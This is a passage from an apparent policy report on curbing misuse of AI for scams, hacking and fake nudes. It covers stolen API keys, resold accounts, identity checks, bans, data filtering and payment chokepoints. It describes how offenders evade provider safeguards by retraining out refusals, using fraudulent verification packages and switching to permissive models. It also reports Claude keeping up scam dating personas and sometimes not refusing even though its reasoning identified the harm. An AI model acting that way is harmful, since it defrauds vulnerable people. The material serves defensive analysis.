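| Hacking help from hosted models | Novices and small-scale offenders | Clear friction up to mid-2026; no measurement of harm prevented |
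| Hacking help from hosted models | Organised and state-backed groups | No measurement; the NCSC's warning suggests that capable substitutes are now in use |
| Ordinary coding for a criminal business | Mostly skilled offenders | Little or none, because the requests look legitimate |
| Phishing emails | Small-scale offenders and organised groups | Weak in tests; no measurement of how many offenders give up |
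| Romance-scam conversations | Small-scale offenders and organised groups | Probably very little, because the messages look innocent |
| Nudify tools and custom deepfakes made with open-weight models | All | None |
| Cloned voices and dedicated face-swapping tools | All | None from a frontier model, except when a chatbot refuses to write the script |

The best evidence concerns casual users, who do the least to get around a refusal. There is hardly any evidence on organised groups, which accounted for most of the harm in the worked example. An AI company could start to fill this gap by checking its own records for how often users who are refused rephrase the request, drop the project or open a new account. Those records wouldn't show what users did after leaving for another service, so the company would also need help from the platforms and payment firms that can see where they go.

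## How AI services can check accounts and stop resold access

A company that hosts a model has its customers' sign-up details, payment methods and network addresses, and usually some record of their past requests. It can act on this information even when each request looks innocent. Intermediaries therefore need accounts that don't lead back to them, and a way to replace the ones they lose.

### Where resold access comes from

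Some intermediaries open accounts in bulk under false names and pay with stolen or disposable cards. Others buy ordinary subscriptions and share each one among many customers. Resold access also comes from stolen access keys, which are secret codes that a customer's software sends with every request so that the provider knows whom to bill.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and describes a supply chain for these keys. Companies accidentally leave keys in public code, phone apps and websites. Thieves collect the keys and sell them through brokers to resellers, who use each one until it stops working. The key's owner pays for the computing, and the activity appears to be the owner's.

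Reliable prices for stolen access are scarce. In *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), the security company Rapid7 places stolen access at the cheap end of the market, alongside free tools and below subscription chatbots, but warns that advertised prices are volatile. A thief pays nothing for the model, so a reseller can charge less than the provider and still make a profit. Some cheap offers are fraudulent. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Anthropic's model Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details to sell to other resellers.

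Many people who buy resold access have no interest in abuse. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, Russia or Iran, and resellers serve people in such places who want an ordinary chatbot or coding assistant. These customers help pay for networks that fraudsters also use.

### Identity and payment checks

An identity check can stop a known fraudster even if all their requests look harmless. It also makes returning harder for a banned seller, because a convincing new identity costs more than a new email address, which is free. Anthropic can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

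Criminals can pay to get past weaker account checks. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. In December 2023, Microsoft obtained a court order to seize the websites where the group sold these accounts and tools for getting past sign-up checks. Fraudulent sign-ups then fell by about 60%. This figure is for general Microsoft accounts. It also has no stated time period, so the fall may not have lasted. But it is a rare measurement of what happens when a company removes a major supplier of false accounts.

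Document checks are harder to pass, but sellers in the misuse market offer ways around those too. Rapid7 found packages that combine face swaps, altered documents and fake video to get a customer through remote identity checks. Anthropic also describes a criminal who tricked victims into completing genuine checks, then took over the verified sessions. Better detection of fake documents would not have helped in that case, because the victims' documents were real.

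Strict checks exclude people who have no suitable documents and discourage those with good reasons for anonymity, such as a journalist's source or someone hiding from an abusive partner. They also leave the company, or a contractor, holding identity documents that thieves might target. It therefore makes sense to reserve the strictest checks for accounts that show signs of resale, although some sellers will then operate for a while before anyone checks them.

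### Patterns across many requests

A case from April 2026 shows that model refusals can fail to stop abuse on a large scale. A studio in China used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins to keep chatting once they used up their allowance. The studio paid real people to handle video calls.

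Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Most of the conversations contained little for it to refuse, because its instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. In a few cases, including some in which people disclosed a serious illness, Claude failed to refuse even though its reasoning identified the harm.

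The studio's accounts were easier to recognise than its conversations because it got access through resellers and spread its requests over many throwaway accounts. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts by checking for account abuse in general. A provider can therefore disrupt a romance scam by finding the reseller, without deciding whether any particular message is fraudulent.

In another case, one account exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Volume alone would be weak evidence, because a busy company can exchange about as many. This account also had network links to a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned.

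To find patterns like these, a provider has to keep and analyse records of what its customers do. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) explains that the company's Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models for other businesses, tracks how often and how severely a customer's content breaks the rules. Customers with confidential or legally regulated data can apply to have this monitoring changed. A hospital or law firm may need such an arrangement, but it can also hide abuse. Anthropic found that one intermediary concealed what its users were asking by using a service that kept no customer data. Providers could limit this degree of privacy to customers whose identity and business they have checked thoroughly.

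### Bans, mistakes and returning sellers

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about eight times the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. The rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or cheaper fake accounts. The totals can include people banned only for living in an unsupported country, and they count a seller with 5,000 banned accounts 5,000 times. Case reviews are more informative but cover far fewer accounts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity.

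The same figures give a rough idea of how often bans are mistaken. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans. If the bans that weren't appealed were mistaken at the same rate as those that were, there would have been about 1.2 million mistaken bans. The real number is probably much lower, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than resellers, who can open another account. Even so, at least 42,000 accounts lost access by mistake, and some of their owners presumably relied on it for work.

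The evidence comes from only a few cases, but it suggests that banned sellers return quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where it isn't available. It also worked with partners to take down the networks the platform used to hide its location. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users could still reach Claude through other companies that kept no data.

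In a second case, Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which was allegedly using Claude's answers to train its own models. The traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Neither Alibaba nor the organisation in the first case sells scam tools, and both probably have more money and staff than someone reselling a jailbroken chatbot. But small sellers can buy accounts from the same kind of network, so they may be able to replace banned accounts almost as quickly.

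Frequent bans can still raise a seller's costs, as frequent repairs to safeguards do. In an invented example, a reseller pays $20 for each account and shares it among ten customers. If the provider takes ten days to ban each account, replacements cost the reseller $6 per customer per month. If it takes one day, they cost $60, which is twice the price of the cheapest unrestricted chatbots. The example suggests that a provider should measure how long sellers' accounts survive as well as how many it closes. It could also publish how long banned operators take to return, which would be more useful to a regulator than the total number of bans.

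### Withdrawing stolen keys

A request made with a stolen key appears to come from the key's owner. If the thief asks for ordinary code, the model has no reason to refuse. Once the provider cancels the key, it stops working for everyone who bought it, whatever they were using it for.

Key theft is hard to notice. Anthropic describes criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a lone political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, with his or her requests mixed in with the owners' normal traffic. Until the theft is noticed, the owner pays the bill and may also have confidential material exposed. Rapid7 points out that stolen AI accounts can contain source code, customer data and legal drafts.

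Cancelling a stolen key also breaks the owner's product until someone installs a new key. Warning the owner first avoids this disruption but gives the thief more time. Spending limits and alerts about unusual use would reduce the damage without cancelling the key, though a limit set too low could stop a lawful service on its busiest day.

Withdrawing access works best against malware that gets new code from a hosted model while it runs. A refusal would block only one request, but cancelling the API key cuts off every infected computer that uses it, which is why Ciancaglini and Sancho call cancellation effectively a kill switch. Cancelling the key doesn't remove the malware or disable functions that work without the model.

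Malware authors could change keys, and the provider would then have to recognise the malware by its requests. They could also avoid the provider by using an open-weight model. Academic researchers built a prototype that did this, but it had to download an 11-gigabyte model onto each infected computer, which is hard to do unnoticed. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt that this kind of malware will become common, partly because a model may write different code for each computer and some of it won't work.

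### Sharing information with other companies

A ban by one provider does little if the seller already has accounts with another. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a second model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third to edit profile pictures. Anthropic gave details to the other AI companies involved and told Apple and Google how the apps had been designed to pass app store review. Each company could see only its own part of the operation, and no part looked especially alarming by itself.

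Anthropic also reports two cases of people turning to other models because of its safeguards. The operator of the life sciences platform programmed it to use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Staff at Zhipu, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, tried to extract hacking abilities from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up after its safeguards interfered, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. Anthropic says they chose these because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and neither case involves an ordinary buyer of scam tools, but the evidence on refusals includes almost no other direct observations of people switching models.

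Companies can share network addresses, payment details and descriptions of a seller's methods without sharing customers' conversations. The main risk is that one company's mistake spreads, and a lawful user who could otherwise have switched providers might lose access everywhere without learning why. A company that receives a warning should therefore treat it as a reason to investigate, and delete the warning if the original company reverses its ban.

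### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

A company can close accounts on its own service, but it needs a court order to seize a seller's website. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a group it calls Storm-2139. The complaint alleges that the group used stolen customer keys and custom software to access the Azure OpenAI Service and bypass its safeguards, then produced thousands of harmful images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

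Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a division of labour typical of a misuse market. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted it and supplied it to customers, often at several price levels, and users made images with it. One informant told Microsoft's lawyers that a single access point had more than 3,500 users, but the claim is unverified and the informant may have been a rival. Three of the seven users Microsoft sued did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules, and may only have wanted free or cheap access.

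The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. When the case became public in January 2025, members speculated about who the defendants were, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Other people posted the lawyers' personal information online. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating any criminal case, and said it was preparing to refer suspects to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere.

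The seizure of the group's domains remains the main known result. Microsoft later said, on a page with entries up to June 2026, that the action cut off the group's revenue, but it mentioned no judgment, arrest or conviction. On the same page, Microsoft reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from two of its phishing cases, so it would probably have mentioned similar results here.

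Microsoft regards the members' reaction as evidence of a powerful deterrent. Their messages show that the lawsuit frightened some of them, but they may have carried on under other names. A count of stolen Azure keys in use before and after the seizure would be better evidence. Anthropic and Rapid7 both report that the wider trade in stolen keys was still thriving in 2026.

Lawsuits put little burden on ordinary customers, since they target a few people and a judge has to approve any seizure. But they are slow and expensive, and defendants in countries that won't cooperate can ignore them. They are most useful when the defendants depend on a website or other asset within the court's jurisdiction.

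### Consent checks for cloned voices

Voice-cloning companies need an additional check, because a customer with a real name and a valid card can still clone someone else's voice. Consumer groups found that several companies have relied on a ticked box to confirm consent. A stronger method is to ask the speaker to read an unpredictable sentence aloud, then compare that recording with the sample the customer wants to clone, to check that the person giving consent is the person whose voice will be cloned.

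The comparison can fail if the fraudster uses a good clone from a less careful service to read the sentence. The company then has to detect synthetic speech, and detectors make mistakes. The check also shuts out some of the people who benefit most from voice cloning, such as those who have lost their speech to illness and have only old recordings. The company needs another way to verify them, perhaps through a clinician.

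A list of protected voices works without the speaker's involvement. The company stores voiceprints, which are numerical descriptions of how people sound, for politicians, celebrities and others at high risk of impersonation, and blocks samples that match closely. Matching that is too strict lets altered recordings through, while matching that is too loose blocks people who happen to sound like someone famous. The list doesn't protect people who aren't on it, such as a grandchild whose voice a scammer copies from a social media video. Protecting everyone would require collecting everyone's voiceprints, which would create a serious privacy risk.

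After a fraud, a company can trace a suspicious recording to the account that made it if the company keeps a record of the audio it generates or adds an inaudible mark to it. This can link several frauds to one customer and give police a lead. But few victims record a scam call, and phone lines compress sound in ways that can damage the mark. If the fraudster used a false name or a stolen account, the trace may lead to another victim. Keeping the audio also means storing private material from lawful customers, such as messages by people who use a cloned voice to speak.

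None of these methods affects a fraudster who runs a voice-cloning model on their own computer.

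## Limiting misuse of models that anyone can download

Anyone who has an open-weight model's files can train out its refusals, but the developer decides what the model learns before release and when to release it. After that, other companies can limit misuse, mainly the sites that host altered versions and the firms that provide services to businesses running those versions for customers.

### Removing harmful material from training data

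A refusal stops a model from using an ability it has. If the model never acquired the ability, an offender gains nothing by training out the refusal. Developers can therefore try removing harmful material from the data before training starts.

The strongest evidence that this works comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some without documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They found these documents with a keyword search and, in some versions, had a second model review the matches. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

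They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, and no defence withstood retraining combined with such prompts.

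The retraining took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good data may be harder to get than computing power, because the biology dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

That obstacle hardly exists for nudity, since pornography is plentiful online. A model also seems to need far fewer examples to learn what something looks like than to learn a body of scientific knowledge. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a proposal to remove pictures of children from the training data of image models. For legal and ethical reasons, they used images of children wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse material.

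The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. Models trained on the filtered data made the target picture less often, but a dozen attempts still gave a 95% chance of getting one. A short retraining removed most of the remaining difference. To simulate perfect filtering, the researchers chose a cartoon character created after an image model was trained. After they retrained the model on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 test images showed the character wearing glasses. They concluded that this kind of filtering gives open-weight models no protection. Filtering also made some of the models worse at producing pictures of playgrounds.

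This result applies to people who retrain a model, or who get a copy from someone who has. Filtering might still put off everyone else, and the history of Stable Diffusion gives some idea of how much. Its developer, Stability AI, trained version 1 on largely unfiltered web images, removed adult content for version 2, and apparently let it back in for the later SDXL after users complained. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, counted the altered versions of each on a large site that specialises in image models:

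| Model | Adult content in training data | Altered versions tagged as sexual | Other altered versions (calculated) | Sexual versions per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Yes | 37,075 | About 76,000 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Mostly removed | 186 | About 900 | 20 |
| SDXL | Apparently yes | 19,015 | About 28,000 | 69 |

Sexual versions fell by more than 99% between the first two models, but other versions fell by almost as much. The second model was unpopular for everything, and users also complained that it was poor at celebrities and artists' styles. Sexual versions fell from 49 to 20 per 100 others, and this drop of about 60% is probably a fairer measure of what filtering did. That figure could be too low if the filter itself drove people away from the second model altogether.

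Neither figure shows how much abuse the filter prevented, because anyone disappointed by version 2 could keep using version 1. If only one developer filters, it may lose users to an unfiltered model. Filtering would prevent more abuse if the developers of all the leading image and video models adopted it before their next big improvement in quality, because offenders would then have to settle for older models.

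A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is not enough to show that its model is hard to misuse. In three sexual Reddit communities, one widely used video model accounted for 40% of the search results for ten open-weight models, compared with 16% in three ordinary communities. Its developer's technical report has one sentence about filtering sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues looked for safety information about all ten models and wrote to the developers. Only one other developer said it had filtered sexual content, and none reported testing whether its model could produce such content after retraining. The search covered only English-language documents, so it may have missed some safety information.

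Developers can also try to suppress an ability after training. Most such methods fail after a little retraining, but Kamachee and colleagues cite one that resisted up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images and still let the model learn from harmless images.

Developers can filter out much less of what a model needs for fraud. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language, where earlier attempts had disappointing results. A scam script requires politeness, persuasion and some idea of how banks talk to their customers, all of which any useful language model has to learn. Similarly, a voice-cloning model learns from recordings of ordinary speech. Developers can, however, identify sexual images and leave them out of the training data.

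### Releasing a model in stages

Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall all the copies. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, perhaps to a limited group. The developer can then see how people misuse it and fix what it can before publishing the weights. Some testers should be able to retrain the model during this stage, because retrained versions cause much of the harm.

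Two releases in 2022 show that a developer loses much of its ability to enforce safeguards when it publishes a model's weights immediately. In April, OpenAI released the image model DALL-E 2 as a hosted service. It filtered the training data, blocked explicit requests and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got the model to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make fake intimate images of particular people. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1 with a filter that users could switch off. Altered versions of the model became standard tools for making fake intimate images. Stability AI had run a beta test before the release, but apparently did not test for this kind of abuse.

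OpenAI didn't later publish DALL-E 2's weights, so this comparison of hosting with open release doesn't directly test a staged release. A hosted model can also cause enormous harm if its owner allows it, as happened with Grok. Still, xAI could restrict Grok within days, while Stability AI could do nothing about copies of version 1.

None of the developers of the ten video models mentioned a staged release. Small companies and university groups may find it hard to run a hosted service before releasing a model for download. A delay also achieves less if a competitor publishes an equally good model in the meantime.

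### Files that copy one person's likeness

Much of the relevant retraining produces a LoRA, which *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* describes as a small add-on file that people can share separately from the model. Many people use LoRAs lawfully, for example to reproduce an artistic style. But when a LoRA contains a woman's likeness, anyone who downloads it can make new pictures of her without finding photographs or training anything. One person's work can therefore serve thousands of others, much as an intermediary's jailbreak does.

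*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the best-known count of models that copy real people. The Oxford researchers collected the records of everything tagged "Celebrity" on the same image-model site up to December 2024 and found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. An initial check showed that uploaders used the tag almost exclusively for realistic likenesses of identifiable people. About 80% of the models carried a LoRA tag, so the usual figure of "nearly 35,000 LoRAs" is a little too high.

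The researchers hand-labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another open-weight image model, from the image-model site and Hugging Face. Just over 2,000 reproduced a real person's likeness, and 96% of those depicted women. Among the 100 most downloaded models with the "Celebrity" tag, 97 depicted women, mostly actors and musicians but also adult performers and internet personalities. Some of the people depicted were barely famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

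The researchers didn't generate images with these models, so they can't say how many people used them to make sexual ones. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models as "sexy" and well under 1% as "nude" or "nsfw", but the site banned sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason not to label their models as sexual. The count also leaves out models that people share privately, which may be more likely to depict a classmate or former partner, since few strangers would search for either.

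Acting against the busiest uploaders would have helped only a little. The most active one had posted 975 models, less than 3% of the total, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted just one. Tips can't have been much of a motive, since all these models together had earned roughly $1,500.

### What happened after the hosting sites' bans

Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown. Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 likeness models there, and suggest that the site mostly waited for complaints. The image-model site banned sexual pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them, as long as the example pictures weren't sexual. Its ban on realistic depictions of children seemed to work better, because the researchers found no models made to produce them.

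In spring 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, the image-model site banned models of real people. 404 Media called this a "major blow" to the trade. Users then archived more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. According to Kamachee and colleagues, some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Another website archives models from the image-model site to get around that site's moderation.

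The re-uploaded models amount to about one in seven of those the Oxford researchers had counted, so the ban probably made most likenesses harder for a casual visitor to find. But some of the other models may have moved elsewhere, and people who had already downloaded a model kept it. Nobody seems to have compared total downloads across all these sites before and after the ban. That would be a better measure than the number of files, because a few popular models can account for much of the use.

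In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched both sites for words that often appear in the names of models made for abuse, and found over 29,000 models. One of the words was "realistic", so many of these may be harmless. But the number suggests that the sites, especially the image-model site, still carry plenty of material for making fake nudes, even if it now depicts fewer named women.

Uncensored language models spread between hosts in much the same way. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the ones they identified on Hugging Face were also on five other large platforms.

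Hosting sites could do more before they publish a file. Hawkins and colleagues propose requiring evidence of consent from anyone who uploads a real person's likeness. Sites could also share digital fingerprints of the files they remove and check new uploads against them. This would catch exact copies, such as those from an archive, but not a file that someone had altered slightly or retrained on the same photographs.

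### Why most customers still use a website

According to the online guides that Hawkins and colleagues reviewed, making a likeness model takes about 15 minutes and as few as 20 photographs. It also takes a powerful consumer graphics card and patience to get the software working. A hobbyist may enjoy that work, but a nudify site requires only one photograph and no skill. If a suitable graphics card costs $1,000, the same money would buy at least 2,000 images from a nudify site at $0.50 or less each.

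There is no good estimate of how many people run these models themselves. The 181 nudify sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey averaged 40.1 million visitors a month, while the Oxford researchers' likeness models averaged roughly 600,000 downloads. The figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that most casual users go to a website.

The Institute says these tools typically run on models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, so the public often uses open-weight models through a business. The seller needs a hosting site only once, to download the model. For as long as it trades, though, it depends on other companies for a web address, computing power, advertising and a way to take payment, and any of them can withdraw its service.

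Some hosting sites also run models for their users. The image-model site reported that its users trained 446,000 LoRAs on the site in 2024. A site that does the training can check the photographs first and refuse the job, as any provider of a hosted model can.

Kamachee and colleagues defend these measures against the objection that the models are already available by citing evidence from online piracy. One study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find it. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, whereas there is no lawful way to buy a fake nude of a classmate. But many people who make such images are teenagers with little technical skill, who seem at least as likely to give up as people looking for pirated films.

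### Whether image and voice models need different rules

Open release has benefits, including for people who work against this trade. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models for others to study, and Creţu and colleagues could test filtering because Stable Diffusion's design was public. Anyone building a detector for fake images can use an open model to produce as many examples as they need. Open models also let small companies compete without permission from a larger one, and let people work with confidential material without sending it off their own computers. Kamachee and colleagues, who blame a few open-weight models for much of the abuse, still argue for safeguards and against a general ban.

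Most of these benefits don't depend on a model being able to produce realistic nudity. A small advertising company would lose little without it, whereas a language model that couldn't write persuasively would be useless to almost everyone. A few families of image and video models also account for most of the sexual content, so rules for a handful of developers could have a wide effect. For language models, hacking is a stronger reason for restrictions, because open models have been only months behind the most capable ones and each release gives people who were refused elsewhere a better substitute.

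Stricter rules for image models would still have drawbacks. Consenting adults also make sexual images, which some jurisdictions may protect as free expression, and doing so takes nearly the same model abilities as making abusive ones. Arkansas passed a law in April 2025 that leaves room for such uses. The state's attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. For an open-weight model, it would be sensible to expect these safeguards to include filtered training data and a published test of what the model can do after retraining.

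Voice models are harder to deal with because their training data has no harmful category of recordings to leave out. A developer could publish a model with a fixed set of voices and run the part that copies new voices only on its own servers. This would disadvantage people who have lost their speech and want to run a copy of their own voice privately. It would also do little to stop fraudsters while commercial voice-cloning services remain easy to misuse, so stronger checks on those services should probably come first.

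## Choosing where to intervene, and cutting off payment

A nudify seller can replace some of the companies it depends on much more easily than others. A chokepoint is a link in the supply chain that few firms provide and that sellers cannot quickly replace.

### How to find a chokepoint

There are four steps:

1. List every service that sellers need to reach customers, deliver the product and get paid.
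2. Count the firms that supply each service, giving more weight to those that serve the busiest sellers.
3. Estimate how long a seller would take to replace each supplier, and what the seller would lose in the meantime.
4. Estimate the harm to lawful customers, including those whom the supplier would cut off by mistake.

It is tempting to stop after the second step, because concentration is much easier to measure than replacement time.

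Research on email spam shows why that would be a mistake. In 2011, a team of computer scientists followed the links in spam messages to online shops and bought some of the goods. One registrar, a company that sells web addresses, had supplied almost 40% of the addresses the spam advertised, but sellers could get new ones for under $1 each. Payment processing was more concentrated and harder to replace. The team's 76 purchases went through only 13 banks, and three banks handled payment for over 95% of the goods advertised.

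Several members of that team later studied what happens when banks close such accounts. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain that a seller who takes cards needs an account with an acquiring bank, which must cover disputed payments if the seller disappears. Payment processors for risky sellers might charge 10% or more of each sale, and they commonly hold back another 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller who loses the account can also lose the withheld money and may need weeks to find another bank, whereas replacing a suspended web address takes minutes and costs a few dollars.

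Suppose a nudify site takes $35,000 a month, about the average implied by the 2025 revenue estimate, and all of it is paid by card. If the site loses its web address and needs a day to redirect customers, it loses about $1,200 in sales. If it loses its bank account and needs three weeks to replace it, it loses about $24,500 in sales and up to $21,000 in held-back revenue, for a total of up to $45,500. If half its customers paid in cryptocurrency during those three weeks, the total would be up to about $33,000.

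An intervention can be useful even if it only raises sellers' costs. Google (2015) reported that studying the supply chain behind fake accounts had allowed it to raise their black-market price by 30–40%.

### What happened when banks closed sellers' accounts

McCoy and colleagues spent about two years following 25 networks that sold drugs and 15 that sold pirated software. They attempted 676 purchases, and 429 succeeded. Working with the banks that had issued their payment cards, they traced each successful purchase to the seller's bank. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints to card companies from owners of the affected brands.

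Nearly all the accounts named in these complaints disappeared within 30 days. The next table shows what happened to sellers after an account fell out of use, whether or not it was named in a complaint.

| Next purchase from the same seller | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
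| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but the share who apparently stopped taking cards was only slightly higher with complaints than without. The two trades differed, however. Among software sellers, 38% of the accounts with complaints were followed by no further successful purchases, compared with 18% of the others. For drug sellers, the figures were 13% and 18%, so complaints didn't seem to put them out of business.

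These percentages come from small numbers, including only 16 software accounts with complaints. Some purchases may also have failed because the seller recognised an investigator. But people in the software trade described the same collapse. One wrote on a Russian-language forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's term for pirated software. Another post a week later said that all the sales networks had closed.

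The campaign against software sellers was more thorough than the one against drug sellers, who also had more money and experience. One large manufacturer complained about every software seller and then about each new account they opened, so a bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately.

Sellers also found ways to resist. Two software networks kept their banks by removing the complaining manufacturer's products while still selling pirated copies of other companies' software. Some drug sellers demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, but this drove away customers as well. One person who earned commission from such a seller reported that only about 10% of orders were completed. Sellers also disguised drug sales with false category codes. When the study began, close to 90% of drug purchases carried the correct code, but by the last two months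 nearly 70% carried a false one, such as the code for groceries or cosmetics.

The same method could work against nudify sites. A tester would only have to buy credits, without uploading anyone's photograph, and ask the card's issuer which bank received the money. Each purchase in the spam research cost at most a few tens of dollars. Finding someone to keep making the purchases would be harder. The software manufacturer wanted to protect its sales and had a clear right to complain, but no large company loses sales to fake nudes. A regulator or funder would probably have to pay for the work for as long as sellers kept opening new accounts.

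### The services behind nudify sites

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined the suppliers of the 181 nudify sites in its 2026 survey. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects sites from attack, served 104 of them, or 58%. Another 28 used Vercel, so these two companies served roughly three quarters of the sites. The earlier review of 85 sites by Lakatos and a colleague found a similar concentration, with Amazon or Cloudflare apparently serving 62.

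The next table applies the first three steps. The replacement times are rough estimates, since nobody has measured them for this trade.

| Service | Suppliers identified | Likely time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering and protecting the site | Cloudflare (104 of 181 sites), Vercel (28) | Hours to days |
| Web address | Namecheap (65 of 181) | Minutes to hours |
| Security certificate for encrypted connections | Google and Let's Encrypt (88% between them) | Minutes |
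| Sign-in button | Google (53 of 85) | Hours |
| Ordinary card payments | Not reliably known | Days to weeks |
| Card payments that reach the seller as cryptocurrency | A few companies identified, but no count | Unknown |
| Telegram's in-app currency | Telegram | No direct replacement, though sellers can use cryptocurrency |

Security certificates show the danger of stopping after the second step. Two organisations issue nearly all of them, but they do so automatically, for free and with very little identity checking. A seller whose certificate was cancelled could quickly get another.

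Hosting and delivery are better targets, but the Institute warns that the software these sites commonly use lets their operators move quickly. It recommends coordination between providers over one-off takedown requests. If Cloudflare and Vercel removed the same sites on the same day and shared what they knew with other providers, sellers would have fewer places to go. The Institute found no sign that these companies knew of their role, so an investigator may first need to tell them.

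Sites can easily replace Google's sign-in service with an email address and password, but removing it would still add friction. Some customers wouldn't bother to register again, and those who had bought credits might struggle to recover them. Removal would also be inexpensive for Google. Its sign-in button appeared on 12 of 20 sites in 2024 and 53 of 85 in the 2025 review. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), it also appeared on six of ten leading sites later that year. The samples differed, but the share stayed at around 60%, which gives little sign of an effective ban.

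A supplier is less likely to make mistakes if it acts against particular sites, after someone has checked what they sell, than if it bans a broad category such as all sexual content. Cloudflare, for example, could cut off particular sites without affecting its many lawful customers.

### How nudify sites take payment

The most detailed early evidence comes from *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2024), a preliminary version of the twenty-site study. In July 2024, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues checked by hand how each site took payment. Seventeen accepted cryptocurrency, including five that accepted nothing else. Eight accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards. Four sites offered discounts of 10% to 20% for paying in cryptocurrency.

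The discount suggests that sellers wanted customers to switch but many preferred not to. It may also reflect the cost of card payments. If processing fees took 10% or more of each sale, as McCoy and colleagues found for risky sellers in 2012, a seller could offer a 10% discount without losing money.

The Institute's 2026 survey covers far more sites, but its automated results are harder to interpret. The Institute detected references to Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20, as well as Visa branding on 19 and Mastercard branding on 14. It did not check whether these payment options worked. A site can display a logo to look trustworthy, or keep a processor's code after losing the account. The Institute found Stripe's code, rather than a mention in the page's content, in only two cases. The Square figure may be inflated because an image site might use the word "square" to describe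 the shape of a picture.

Automated scans can also miss payment routes. This one found references to cryptocurrency on only 24 of the 181 sites (13%), compared with 85% in the manual study two years earlier. Cryptocurrency is very unlikely to have become that much less common. Anyone who uses these surveys to judge an enforcement action should therefore compare results from the same method and confirm the important ones by attempting a purchase.

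The Institute followed payments more closely on 28 busy sites and found several ways around ordinary card processing.

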